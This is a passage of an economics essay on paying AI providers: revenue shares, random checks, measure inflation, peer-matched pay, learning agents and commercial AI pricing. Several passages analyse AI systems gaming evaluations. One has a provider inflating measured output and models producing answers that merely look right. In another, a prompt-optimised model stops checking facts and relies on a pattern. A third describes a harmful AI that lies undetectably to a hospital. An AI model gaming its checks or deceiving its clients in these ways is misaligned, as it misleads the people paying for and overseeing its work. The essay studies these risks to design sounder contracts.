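Random errors in the measure do the least harm. Suppose the client sees y + ε instead of the true output y, where the error ε averages zero whatever the provider does. The provider's expected pay is

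E[α(y + ε)] = αE[y]

so a provider that cares only about its average pay behaves as if the client saw y itself.

Shao and Fang (2025), in *Incentivizing Truth Exploration and Honest Reporting*, consider an investor who hires an expert to research the market. She never observes the true state of the market, only the value of her portfolio, which depends on his advice and on random noise that averages zero. If she gives him a share of that value, the noise doesn't change his reasons for doing the research. (Shao and Fang design a different contract, which comes close to the best one that leads the expert to report honestly.)

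Noise does matter if the expert has limited liability. Suppose his advice is worth 10, and the measured value is equally likely to be 20 too high or 20 too low. A half share of the measured value would be 15 or −5, which averages 5. If the client can't collect the 5 he owes in the bad case, his average pay rises to 7.5. His incentives also get weaker. Another 1 of real value raises his pay only when the error is in his favour, so it adds 0.25 to his average pay instead of 0.5.

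### When checking costs money

In an extension of their model, Sreenivas and Larson let the client pay a fixed cost to check each answer. The cost lowers her payoff by the same amount at every share, so the best share is still √τ, where τ is the share at which the provider starts to work. At that share she keeps M(1 − √τ)² before paying for the checks, where M is the model's accuracy ceiling. If checking costs more than this, she does better not to hire the provider.

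If a correct answer is worth 100 and we ignore start-up tokens, the limit for Llama 3B is 82 × (1 − 0.227)² = 49 per question. If checking costs 55, the client won't offer a contract, even though the work could create a surplus of 65.

The best share does change if the cost of checking depends on the quality of the work. Sreenivas and Larson point out that bad code may fail to compile, so it can take little time to reject. If a correct answer costs 20 more to check than a wrong one, the client keeps less of each improvement, and the best share falls from √τ to √(0.8τ), or from 22.7% to 20.3%.

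Checking costs can also affect which model she prefers. In the earlier example with two Llama models and start-up tokens, she kept 44.6 with the 3B model and 37.2 with the 1B model. If the 3B model's answers cost over 7.4 more to check than the 1B model's, she would prefer the 1B model, even though it is less accurate.

### Checking at random

The client doesn't have to check every answer. Suppose she checks each one with probability p, pays a share α/p of its value if she checks it, and pays nothing otherwise. The provider's expected pay is

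p × (α/p) × E[y] = αE[y]

which is the same as before, but she now pays for only a fraction p of the checks. In the Llama example, she could check one answer in ten and pay 227 for each correct one she finds, instead of 22.7 for every correct answer. A checking cost of 55 then comes to 5.5 per question, and she keeps 43.5 from a provider she would otherwise not have hired.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* shows that when the client relies on costly checks, no contract of this kind is best, because she can always do slightly better by checking less often and paying more. For example, she would do better to check one answer in a million and pay more than to check one in a hundred.

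The client may have a limit on what she can pay. If she can pay at most 100 per answer, she must check at least 22.7% of answers to keep the same incentives. The checks then cost 12.5 per question, and she keeps 36.5.

Rare checks also raise the client's payments if the provider dislikes risk. For example, a provider might value a payment of w at √w, so that each extra unit of money matters less to it. It then values a guaranteed payment of αy at √(αy), and a payment of βy made only if the answer is checked, which happens with probability p, at p√(βy). These are equal when β = α/p², so the client pays αy/p on average. Checking one answer in ten would therefore multiply the client's average payment by ten. This problem mostly disappears if the provider answers many questions. With 10,000 questions, 63% accuracy and one check in ten, chance typically changes total pay by only about 4%.

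The method fails if the provider can predict the checks. Suppose the client checks 22.7% of answers and pays 100 for each checked answer that is correct, and the provider knows which questions she will check. It uses the efficient 627 tokens on each of those and none on the rest. She finds that 78% of the answers she checks are correct, although only 18% of all answers are. Her payments equal the full value of the work, so she loses the cost of checking.

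The provider also has to trust the client to carry out the checks. Once the client has the work, she would rather skip them, since each one costs her the checking fee and the provider's payment. *Beyond Self-Resolution* suggests choosing what to check with a public source of random numbers or a random seed fixed in advance, so that neither party can influence the choice.

### When the provider can inflate the measure

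Random errors cancel out on average, but a provider may be able to inflate the measure. For example, a consultant can count next year's savings as this year's, and a language model can produce answers that look right to a hurried grader.

Suppose producing real output e costs the provider e²/2, and inflating the measure by g costs it kg²/2. A higher k makes the measure harder to inflate. The client sees only the total e + g and pays the provider a share α of it.

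1. The provider maximises α(e + g) − e²/2 − kg²/2, so it chooses e = α and g = α/k.
2. The client receives the real output and pays for the measured output, so she keeps α − α²(1 + 1/k).
3. Her best share is k/(2(k + 1)), which leaves her k/(4(k + 1)).

| Difficulty of inflation, k | Best share | Real output | Inflation | Measured output | Client keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
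| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

At the best share, measured output is always 0.5, so the client can't use it to judge whether she is getting good work. She does worse if she ignores inflation and offers half. When k is 1, measured output then rises to 1, but half of it is inflation, and she pays the provider the full value of the real half.

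A larger share doesn't improve the mix either. It increases real output and inflation in the same proportion, because the ratio between them depends only on k. (Selling the provider the output itself for a fee would still work, since it would gain nothing by deceiving itself.)

Inflation is an extreme case of a problem that Holmström and Milgrom analysed in 1991. In their multitask model, an agent divides his effort among several tasks, some of which the principal can measure better than others. If she pays for a task she can measure, he may neglect the rest. Suppose a consultant will work ten hours for a flat fee and doesn't mind how he spends them. An hour spent looking for savings is worth 1 to the client, and an hour spent looking for risks is worth 2, but she can measure only the savings. Under the flat fee, he spends all ten hours looking for risks, as she asks, and his work is worth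 20. If she adds even a 1% share of the savings, he spends all ten hours looking for savings, and his work is worth 10. So a weak incentive, or none, can be best even when the client measures one task perfectly.

### When a second evaluation is worth buying

The client can make inflation harder by using a better measure, such as an expert's review, but better measures usually cost more. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* studies a client who first sees a cheap, rough signal and can then buy a finer evaluation. Her contract states in advance after which signals she will buy the evaluation and what she will pay the provider in each case.

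The earlier ten-question test can show when the second evaluation is worth buying. The good model costs 30 and answers 80% of questions correctly, while the free model answers 50% correctly. Suppose the client can mark one question for nothing, and can then mark nine more at a total cost of d. Each of these contracts makes the good model just worth running:

| When she marks nine more | What earns the bonus | Bonus | Average payment | Average checking cost |
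|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | A correct first answer | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| After a correct first answer | All nine correct | 282 | 30.3 | 0.8d |
| After a wrong first answer | All nine correct | 1,160 | 31.1 | 0.2d |

If the nine questions cost less than 1.4 to mark, the client should mark them after a correct first answer. If they cost between 1.4 and about 244, it is cheaper to mark them after a wrong first answer, because the good model gets the first question wrong only a fifth of the time. If they cost more than that, she should mark only the first question. The last contract in the table is odd because it rewards the provider only after a mistake, and even an honest provider gets the bonus less than 3% of the time. It keeps the cost of checking down, but a provider that dislikes risk would want much more money to accept it.

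The same pattern appears in the paper's experiment with software repair tasks from SWE-bench. The client wants the provider to run GPT-5, the best of six OpenAI models, and can run two tests followed by eight more. When tests are cheap, the client runs the extra eight under the best contract if the first two pass. When tests cost more, the client runs the extra eight if the first two fail, and when tests are very expensive, the client never runs them. When the paper also varied the number of tests, three followed by 17 worked best.

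Another experiment uses AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts, and a provider that can run GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o. The free signal is whether an answer is longer than 250 characters. For the finer evaluation, a human compares the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. An answer that wins is worth $2 to the client. The best contract pays $0.03 for a long answer without further checks. It sends short answers to the human and pays $0.47 for each one that wins. The provider then runs GPT-4o, its most expensive model, and the client keeps $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract that doesn't adapt.

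The contract treats a shorter answer as a sign of GPT-4o because GPT-4o mini tends to write longer ones. The provider is assumed to choose only which language model to run, but a real provider could also instruct the cheaper one to write less, so it could manipulate answer length too. The dollar figures depend on OpenAI's public prices and the assumed $2 reward.

Checking can also cost as much as the client stands to gain. In one example from the paper, work costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the client, so the first best is 1. To get the work done, the client has to pay the provider 1 and spend another 1 on an inspection, because without it she can't tell whether the work was done. That leaves her nothing. A revenue share otherwise guarantees at least 1/n of the first best, where n is the number of possible actions, but this guarantee fails when she has to pay to see the output. *Clause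 for Concern* (Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues) gives the same example. It appears to be an earlier version of the paper, since the two have the same five authors and overlapping results.

Random inspection would solve the client's problem in this example if she could promise any payment. If she inspected half the time and paid 2 when she found good work, she would keep 0.5. If she inspected one time in a hundred and paid 100, she would keep 0.99. To rule out such contracts, the paper considers two restrictions, and either is enough to ensure that a best contract exists:

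- The client can't commit to how often she will inspect, so the provider believes she will choose at random only if she is equally happy to inspect or not.
- An inspection can lower the provider's pay but not raise it, as when a closer look at some code reveals bugs.

The second restriction brings the client's payoff in the example back to zero. If she inspects half the time, she also has to pay 2 for uninspected work. With the 0.5 she spends on inspections, the total is more than the work is worth. In some other cases, random inspection still helps under either restriction.

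The best contract can also be hard to find. The paper gives efficient methods for cases where the provider has few models, or where evaluations are independent and tend to give better models higher scores. Without either condition, finding even an approximately best contract is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known and researchers believe none exists.

### When nobody sees the result

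The client cannot pay the expert a share of the revenue if nobody ever learns what a decision earned and no available measure rises and falls with its value. A flat fee gives the expert no reason to work, so the client has to find something else related to the truth and pay him for matching it.

One possibility is to base the payment on a noisy signal of the truth, such as early sales. Suppose the company in the launch example must pay the expert before it knows any product's profits, but early sales correctly indicate the state of the market 70% of the time. The company could pay him 80 whenever the sales agree with his recommendation. An expert who did the study would collect this 70% of the time and average 56, while one who guessed would average 40. The difference of 16 covers the cost of the study, and the company keeps 44 on average.

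If the signal is right only 60% of the time, the payment has to be 160, and the company keeps 4. At 55%, the expert would cost more than the 100 his information is worth. At 50%, the signal gives no information about the market, so no payment based on it can motivate research.

For a signal to motivate any feasible study, Xia requires that the company could work out how likely each state was if it could observe the signal as often as it liked. A signal with only two values, such as high or low sales, can't meet this condition when there are three states, such as a flop, a modest success and a hit.

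A signal that is useful for making decisions isn't necessarily good for motivating an expert. Xia compares the 70% signal with one that is positive half the time in a good market and a fifth of the time in a bad one. Each signal is better for some decisions, but motivating research always costs less with the first. In the launch example, using the second would raise the expert's average pay from 56 to about 65.

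Xia also assumes that the expert can learn about the signal only by learning about the state. If he could forecast early sales directly, he might study those and ignore long-term profits, another case of working on the measure instead of the task.

### Experts who check one another

If there is no outside signal, the company can compare reports from several experts. Azrieli shows that the cheapest contract pays them only when all their reports agree. In the launch example, the company could hire two experts and pay each of them 32 if they gave the same recommendation. If one does the study, the company can treat his report as the correct answer, and 32 for matching it is again just enough to make the other do the study too. The company pays 64 and keeps 36, without learning how the product did.

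Some organisations already use this idea. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, lets clients give the same task to several workers and pay only for matching answers. In a 2013 trial at the US National Science Foundation, applicants reviewed one another's grant proposals, and the ranking of each applicant's own proposal depended partly on how closely their reviews matched the overall view.

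The weakness is that experts can agree without doing any work. If both always say "launch", each gets 32, twice what he would make by studying, and the company pays 64 for useless advice. Azrieli replies that experts who can't communicate may find it hard to agree on an answer in advance, so the truth may be the easiest thing to agree on. This argument is less convincing when one answer is the obvious guess. Experts who rely on the same faulty source will also agree, however hard they work.

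The company can save money by hiring the second expert only occasionally, but this raises the same problem as random checks. If it hires him one time in ten and pays the first expert only on those occasions, it has to offer the first expert 320 for a match.

With many advisers, paying each one based on a comparison with the others can work much better than giving each a share of the joint result. *Beyond Self-Resolution* studies a decision that depends on two facts, with a separate group of advisers reporting on each. If each group has 21 members who are each right 70% of the time, one person's report almost never changes the decision. So if payment depends only on the decision and its outcome, as a revenue share does, an adviser's reward for honesty is at most 3% of the largest possible payment. If the client instead pays him for matching the majority of the others in his group, the reward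 is about 37% of the largest possible payment.

### When there is no true answer

Sometimes there isn't a correct answer even in principle. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study people who compare pairs of answers from a language model and say which they prefer. Companies use these judgments to train models. Two careful people may disagree, so a mismatch doesn't prove that either was careless. Liu and colleagues propose checking whether each person's own judgments are consistent with one another.

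The paper then compares a payment that rises in a straight line with measured quality to a bonus for reaching a set score. It measures how far each falls short of what the company would earn if it could see quality perfectly. With n checked judgments, the shortfall under the linear payment shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and no contract can make it shrink faster. Under a bonus, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Quadrupling the checks therefore cuts the first shortfall to a quarter, but the second only to slightly less than half. A bonus does far better when people choose between a few fixed levels of effort, but here they can choose any level of care.

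This linear contract pays a share of measured consistency rather than of revenue. The model assumes that careless people answer at random, but someone who always chose the longer answer would be consistent without reading either answer.

### Settling advice against outside evidence

*Beyond Self-Resolution* proposes a general rule for such cases: advice may influence the client's decision, but not the evidence that determines the adviser's pay. In its example, a client wants to move a computer system and asks several AI providers for plans and forecasts. If a single language model reads the proposals, picks the winner, judges the result and sets the payments, a persuasive proposal can influence all four steps. The client should use the proposals only to make her decision, and pay each provider according to evidence it didn't write, such as hidden tests, execution logs, a later audit or other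 providers' reports.

An adviser may still be able to influence the evidence somewhat, or know about a bias in the evaluator that he can exploit. Let ε be the most that these flaws can change the probability of any verdict, and let L be the difference between his highest and lowest pay. The paper proves that the flaws reduce his expected gain from honesty by at most 2Lε. The bound includes a factor of 2 because the evaluator may mark an honest report down and a dishonest one up.

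For example, suppose an adviser would gain 10 by being honest if the evidence were perfect, and his pay can vary by 50. If ε is 5%, he could lose up to 5 of that gain, so he still does better by being honest as long as he has less than 5 to gain from swaying the decision. If his private interest is larger, the client can raise his pay, because doubling all the payments also doubles the remaining 5. But if ε is 10%, the flaws in the evidence can cancel the whole gain however much she pays because, as with inflation, higher pay rewards the manipulation as much as the work.

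In that case, the client needs better evidence. Suppose she has a slower, more expensive evaluation that the adviser can't influence, and she uses it with probability p. The possible loss then falls from 10 to 10(1 − p). If the adviser has a private interest of 4, she has to use the better evaluation more than 40% of the time to be sure that he does better by being honest.

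## What happens when the provider, or both sides, learn by trial and error?

The providers in most of the earlier examples know which option pays best and take it. A learned system has to find this out by trying options and seeing what they earn, and the buyer may be learning at the same time. In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, Sreenivas and Larson pair two learning programs, a Sender that sells advice and a Receiver that pays for it with a share of its reward.

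### An adviser with its own preferences

The Receiver moves around a ten-by-ten grid that contains one apple and one diamond. Whenever it collects either, another appears elsewhere. It earns 1 for each apple and nothing for a diamond. It sees about 10% of the grid if its view extends one cell in each direction, and about 50% if its view extends five. The Sender sees the whole grid but can't move, so it can only recommend steps.

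The Sender's own rewards depend on an angle θ. It earns cos θ for each apple the Receiver collects and sin θ for each diamond. At 0° both programs are rewarded only for apples. At 60° an apple is worth 0.5 to the Sender and a diamond 0.87, and at 90° only diamonds count. At 180° the Sender loses 1 for every apple.

Before each episode, or round of the game, the Sender proposes a contract with two numbers. The first, p, is the probability that it recommends the best step for the Receiver; otherwise it recommends the best step for itself. The second, c, is the share of the Receiver's reward that the Sender will take. The Receiver sees both numbers and either accepts or gets no advice in that episode. The Sender, as the seller, sets the share here, whereas the client usually set it in the earlier examples.

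The Sender has 36 possible contracts, with six values for each of the two numbers. It tries them at random at first and increasingly picks the one that has earned it the most. The Receiver learns which contracts to accept and, separately, when to follow the advice. When it ignores the advice, it heads for the nearest apple in view, or moves at random if it sees none. Sreenivas and Larson trained the programs for 2,000 episodes, tested them on 100 more, and repeated this ten times. For comparison, they ran a version in which the Sender chooses p but cannot charge.

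### What the Sender charges

The table gives average rewards per episode. The shares for the five-cell view are averages inferred from the two programs' rewards.

| Receiver's view | Angle | Free advice: Receiver | Free advice: Sender | Share charged | Paid advice: Receiver | Paid advice: Sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cell | 0° | 53.7 | 53.7 | 80% or more | 6.3 | 78.5 |
| 1 cell | 60° | 11.0 | 49.4 | 80% or more | 3.8 | 50.5 |
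| 1 cell | 90° | −6.3 | 47.7 | varied | −3.4 | 34.8 |
| 1 cell | 180° | −6.2 | −35.4 | 0 | −8.4 | −33.9 |
| 5 cells | 0° | 53.7 | 53.7 | about 60% | 20.1 | 81.0 |
| 5 cells | 60° | 43.3 | 18.2 | about 45% | 23.6 | 34.0 |
| 5 cells | 90° | 35.3 | −3.4 | about 50% | 20.2 | 6.5 |
| 5 cells | 180° | 31.8 | −74.8 | about 65% | 11.3 | −55.0 |

When the two programs have similar goals, the Sender gives honest advice and takes most of the reward. The share it can take depends on the Receiver's average reward when acting alone, which is −20.8 with the narrow view and 11.7 with the wide one. Honest advice raises this to about 53.7 in both cases. With the narrow view, the Receiver gains by accepting even if it keeps almost nothing. With the wide view, it should refuse any share above 78%, because it would then keep less than 11.7. The Sender can only set shares in steps of 20 percentage points, so the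 most it can take is 60%, which is the share it learned to set.

A Receiver that sees more also gets better advice when the advice is free. At 60°, the Receiver with the narrow view collects 31 apples and 62 diamonds per episode, because the Sender mostly recommends what suits itself. With the wide view, the Receiver collects 65 apples and 8 diamonds, because it can rely more on what it sees and the Sender therefore has to offer advice worth following.

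Charging a share can make the advice more honest. At 60° with the narrow view, it raises the number of apples from 31 to 46 and halves the number of diamonds. Honest advice costs the Sender some of its own reward, so it is worth giving only if the share is larger than

ĉ = (Sender's loss from honest advice) / (Receiver's gain from it)

The free-advice results suggest that, at 60°, honesty lowers the Sender's payoff by about 30 and raises the Receiver's by about 43, so the share must exceed roughly 70% for the Sender to benefit from honesty. At 90°, the Sender loses about 65 and the Receiver gains about 60, so even a 100% share would not be enough.

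The Receiver doesn't benefit from this honesty. At 60° with the narrow view, it earns 3.8 when it pays for mostly honest advice and 11.0 when it gets selfish advice for free. Across all twelve combinations of angle and view that Sreenivas and Larson tested, the two programs together earned less when the Sender could charge. At 0° the Sender is already rewarded for apples, so a share can't improve its advice, but with the narrow view the joint reward still falls from 107 to 85. A Receiver that paid 80% and refused about one contract in seven would produce roughly these figures, because each refusal leaves it searching almost blind.

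At 180° with the narrow view, the Sender gives only selfish advice and takes no share of the Receiver's reward. Sreenivas and Larson attribute this to the Receiver learning that the advice has no value. But the Receiver scores −8 with the advice and −21 alone, perhaps because chasing diamonds takes it past more apples than wandering at random does. A simpler explanation for the zero share is that the Receiver's reward is negative, so taking a share of it would lower the Sender's own reward. With the wide view, the share stays well above zero even at 180°, and both programs do about as well as they would if the Receiver acted alone.

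Prices are high partly because the Receiver searches poorly. In another version, the Receiver explores systematically when it sees no apple. At 0° with the narrow view, this raises what it keeps under a contract from 6.3 to 24.9 and lowers the Sender's reward from 78.5 to 59.9.

The Sender can't charge much for advice that barely benefits the Receiver. In a simpler experiment, a professor recommends students to a recruiter. A third of the students are strong. The recruiter gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 from any hire. The professor does best by recommending every strong student and half of the weak ones, so that the recruiter just breaks even. The programs came close to this, with average rewards of 0.54 for the professor and 0.06 for the recruiter. When the professor could also charge a share, the rewards were 0.55 and 0.02.

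The design of the experiments limits what they can show about buying information. The Sender always keeps its promise about p, so they can't test whether a share would stop it from overstating the quality of its advice. The advice takes it no effort to produce, so they can't test whether a share motivates effort either. The high shares may also reflect the bargaining power of a single Sender that makes take-it-or-leave-it offers. A Receiver that could set the share itself, or choose among several Senders, might keep much more.

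### Leading a learner on

Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, study a client who knows that her provider learns by trial and error. They assume that the provider has no regret, meaning that in the long run it earns nearly as much as it would have by always taking the best single action. If the client keeps offering the best fixed share, she does about as well as she would with a provider that knows its best option from the start.

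The buyer can sometimes do better by changing the terms over time. Suppose a success is worth 60 to her. The provider can idle at no cost and never succeed, make a moderate effort that costs 10 and succeeds half the time, or make a full effort that costs 30 and always succeeds. The best fixed shares to pay the provider are one third and two thirds, each of which leaves her 20 per round on average.

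Now suppose there are 100 rounds and the client pays slightly more than two thirds of the revenue for the first 50, then nothing. Many common learning algorithms are "mean-based", meaning they favour the action with the best total so far, counting what each action would have earned in every round. After 50 rounds, full and moderate effort both have totals of about 500. Once the pay stops, each round takes 30 off the total for full effort and 10 off the total for moderate effort. The provider therefore switches to moderate effort and stays with it to the end, because the total for moderate effort remains above zero for another 50 rounds. The client gets 30 per round without paying in the second half, which brings her average over the whole period to 25. By the end, the provider has lost its earnings from the first half.

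Guruganesh and colleagues prove that, if the client uses only linear contracts, its best plan against a mean-based learner is always to offer a fixed share for some time and then zero. In some jobs, the provider also earns more than it would under the best fixed share.

A more careful learner also checks, for each action it has taken, whether it would have done better by always replacing that action with another. In the example, it would find that it should have idled whenever it chose moderate effort. Against such a "no-swap-regret" learner, no sequence of contracts beats the best fixed one. The trick also requires the client to know when the relationship will end, and even mild uncertainty about the end date removes much of her advantage.

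In these results, the odds of success for each action stay the same. Collina, Roth and Shao (2023), in *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents*, let conditions change in any way, even against the client's interests. Their method forecasts the conditions in each round and chooses a contract accordingly. The client does nearly as well as she would have under the best fixed policy, taking into account how the provider would have responded to it. The provider must have no swap regret and not know much more than the client about how conditions will change. An earlier version of this approach also assumed that when actions were almost equally good for the provider, the provider would choose the one that was best for the client. Collina and colleagues remove this assumption for linear contracts.

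### Room for mistakes

The best share often leaves the provider indifferent between options, so a small error can change his choice. In the example of the consultant looking for savings, a 50% share earns him 16 from either the quick look or the full study, while the client keeps 20 from the quick look and 50 from the study. If he slightly misjudges his payoffs and chooses the quick look, she loses 30. At 55%, he earns 21 from the study and 18 from the quick look, so he would have to be wrong by at least 3 to choose badly. The higher share costs her 5 when he does the study.

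Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, work out how much such a margin costs the client in general. They assume that revenues and costs lie between 0 and 1, and that the agent picks whichever action is worst for the client among those that earn him within δ of the most he could get. They use the same remedy that Bernasconi and colleagues used for misjudged costs. The client starts from the contract that would be best if the agent made no mistakes, and gives him an extra fraction of whatever she would have kept. If the original contract would have earned her V without mistakes, giving him a fraction of √δ leaves her with at least V − 2√δ + δ.

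If δ is 0.01, she can lose up to 0.19, so small mistakes can lead to much larger losses. For some jobs with many actions, she can't avoid a loss close to this limit. When the original contract is a share, the remedy raises that share. For example, giving the provider 10% of the client's half raises the provider's share from 50% to 55%.

The possibility of mistakes doesn't by itself make a pure share the best contract. Bacchiocchi and colleagues point out that when δ is very small, the problem is almost the same as the ordinary one, in which another contract often does better than a pure share.

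### When the provider is wrong about the job

A provider can also choose carefully but from false beliefs. Suppose the consultant thinks the full study always finds the saving of 125, when it really finds it 80% of the time. A bonus of 34 is then enough to persuade him. The client pays 27.2 on average and keeps 72.8, which is more than the surplus of 66 because the consultant loses 6.8. If she paid him a share instead, she would have to offer about 35% to get the study. She would keep 65, and he would make a profit of about 1.

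If the provider instead thinks the study succeeds only 60% of the time, he won't do it for less than an 86% share. The client would then do better to offer 10% and get the quick look.

*Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar pattern in small simulations with five possible situations, three actions and three steps. When the agent had the wrong model of how its actions changed the situation, the principal promised more but paid less, because the promised payments came due less often than the agent expected. The agent overestimated its earnings, and the principal earned more than when both used the same model.

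The principal also has to find out what the agent believes. In a second set of simulations, it started with 300 candidate models of the agent and ruled out candidates by watching the agent's actions. With three steps per episode, it identified the agent's model over 200 episodes, but with only one step it sometimes settled on a wrong one. A buyer of information could seldom use this method, because she would have to see the provider's actions. Yılmaz and colleagues don't restrict the contracts to revenue shares, and they leave theoretical guarantees for future work.

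### Do language models respond to a share?

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) uses a text game to test whether a language model acts on its share. In the game, one agent bears the cost of information that helps another. Each agent has to choose among several options, one of which is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. That other agent can either answer a question of its own, worth 0.35, or look up the unsafe option at a cost of k and post a warning.

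To isolate the effect of the share, Malenfant scripted the partner so that a lookup always led to a team success worth 1 in total, of which the model under test received a share α. Looking it up then earns α − k, so it pays only if α is above 0.35 + k. At a cost of 0.1, for example, the share has to be above 45%. Three models followed this rule closely across nine different costs. The table gives the proportion of decisions in which each model looked up the information:

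| Model | Lookup loses 0.05 | Lookup breaks even | Lookup gains 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | 99.8% |

Two other models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5, kept looking up the information most of the time even when their share was too small to cover the cost. Fable did so in 98% of the decisions where looking it up meant a loss, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Opus did so in 46% of such decisions, counting those far from the break-even point. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritized keeping the partner safe. A client who raised the share for such a model would mostly pay more for lookups she was already getting.

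But this generosity didn't carry over to the full game, where the partner was also a language model. There, Fable looked up the information 56% of the time when doing so was free and 6% of the time when it cost 0.15. Its team never succeeded, whatever the lookup cost. So a model's response to a share in one setting is a poor guide to its response in another.

Malenfant also used a program that repeatedly rewrote each model's instructions to raise its score in the game. For Muse, this increased team success from 22% to 100% but reduced lookups from 51% to almost zero. The new instructions were to treat the most attractive option as the unsafe one, which happened to be correct in that version of the game. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke this pattern and to zero when he reversed it. This is the kind of low-effort method that Carroll's client fears. It did no harm while the pattern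 held, but a client who paid only for results would have had no warning that Muse had almost stopped checking the facts.

Malenfant's solution is to reward a lookup only if it improves the result. He replays each game with and without the lookup, using versions that look identical but have different unsafe options, so a fixed guess can't always work. Models given instructions written this way kept looking up the information after the pattern changed, although several smaller models still made poor use of the warnings.

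Su argues that a client should measure how a system responds to an incentive before relying on it. The client must be able to set the incentive, and the system to observe it, before the system acts. The incentive must also depend on verified results. Finally, it must change what the system can do or what it receives, because a system with the same options and payoffs under two contracts has the same best choice under both. Su proposes changing one term at a time and checking whether the system's behaviour changes.

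Su's evidence is limited. In the experiment with the assistant tasks, extra computing raised success and talk of incentives didn't, but extra computing would help even a system that ignored rewards. Su's larger test is a simulation in which the agent is designed to respond to incentives. Malenfant's results show that text alone can change what a model does, at least when the text states what each available action will earn.

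### Paying the firm or rewarding the model

When the client pays the firm that runs the model, changing the firm's share of the revenue affects the model's answers only if the firm changes something in response.

Besides changing the model or its token budget, the firm can pass the share on through instructions, as Malenfant did by stating the payoffs in the prompt. The effect depends on how strongly the model responds to the stated payoffs, which varied widely across models. If the firm builds the share into the training reward, as in the grid experiments, the model may learn shortcuts, and what it learned can persist after the client changes the share.

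### When the system wants something else

A share works poorly on a system whose goals oppose the client's. At 180°, the Sender in the grid loses 1 for every apple that the Receiver gains. If we ignore the cost of moving, a share c turns the Sender's reward into −(1 − c) times the Receiver's, so for any share below 100%, the Sender still does best when the Receiver does worst. A system that, unlike this Sender, didn't value the share would have no reason to change its behaviour.

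*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies how to use an AI whose goal may be to help or to harm. The model has no payments. A designer, such as a hospital, can control only which facts about its patients the AI sees. The AI reports how these facts relate to the need for treatment, and the designer treats the groups in which at least half of the patients appear to need it.

Suppose that 40% of patients need a risky treatment. Treating one of them is worth 1, and treating anyone else is worth −1. Without the AI, the designer treats nobody and gets 0. Now the designer gives the AI a fact that divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In both the best and the worst case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment. In the best case, the AI reports this and the designer gains 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the AI reports that nobody in the smaller group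 needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. This agrees with the known overall rate of 40%, so the designer can't detect the lie, treats the larger group and loses 0.6 per patient. If these are the only two possibilities, the designer should use the AI only if the chance of the best case is above 60%.

The designer can limit the damage by choosing a fact that singles out a smaller group. If the group contains 19% of patients, the AI can't claim that half of the remaining 81% need treatment, because that would contradict the known rate. It can cause wrong treatment only in the small group, so the most the designer can gain or lose is 0.19. The AI is then worth using if the chance that it is helpful is above 50%. This limit holds whatever the AI's objective, but the designer needs reliable data on the overall need for treatment and the size of each group.

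## How are AI services paid for today, and how close is that to a revenue share?

Sellers of AI services charge for usage, for each employee who has access, or for each completed task. A fourth option would be to charge a share of the client's revenue or savings.

Suppose a company's AI customer service agent has failed to solve a problem, and solving it would be worth $20 to the company. Another attempt would cost the provider $0.50 in computing and have a 10% chance of success. The attempt is worth $2 on average, so the provider ought to make it.

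| Payment basis | Provider's gain from this attempt | Gain if the attempt were hopeless | What the provider can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per token, at 20% above cost | $0.10 | $0.10 | Whether the tokens were needed |
| Per seat | −$0.50 | −$0.50 | How little computing it spends |
| $2 per resolved case | −$0.30 | −$0.50 | Whether the problem was solved |
| 30% of the value created | $0.10 | −$0.50 | Whether the gain would have come anyway |

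Only the 30% share leads the provider to make an attempt when it is worthwhile and stop when it isn't. A provider paid by the token profits from both attempts. A provider paid by the seat loses money on both, but may still make some effort to keep the client.

Salesforce, a large seller of business software, uses versions of the first three at once. According to Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, a client can pay for usage at $0.10 for each action an agent takes, or pay $125 a month for each employee with unmetered access. The Help Agent, which answers customers' questions, costs $2 per resolution.

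In *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*, Sierra gives another argument against per-seat pricing. A company that charges for each human support worker who uses its software loses revenue if its AI resolves so many cases that clients need fewer workers. This conflict is real, though the argument also favors Sierra's own business, which sells AI agents and not seats.

### What a flat fee pays for

Salesforce used to charge $2 for every conversation, resolved or not. It says its agent resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries on its own help site. At that resolution rate, a client with 100 conversations would now pay $140 instead of $200. Salesforce would also earn $2 for each additional conversation it resolved, whereas before it earned nothing extra.

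Other sellers charge less. AWS Marketplace's *Zendesk Add-Ons* lists agents from Zendesk, which makes customer-service software, at $1.50 per resolution. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, has charged $0.50 since April 2026. *Outcome-Based Pricing Models* (Mitchell, 2026) lists Fin, an agent from the software company Intercom, at $0.99.

All of these are flat bonuses on a yes-or-no measure. Such a bonus equals a revenue share only if every resolution is worth the same. Otherwise the provider's share varies from case to case. For example, a $2 fee is 100% of the value of a $2 case but 10% of the value of a $20 case.

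Suppose a client has nine password resets for every refund dispute. Resolving a reset is worth $2 to the client and costs the provider $0.20. Resolving a dispute is worth $20 to the client and costs the provider $3.

| Contract | Profit on a reset | Profit on a dispute | Client keeps from ten cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 per resolution | $1.80 | −$1.00 | $0 |
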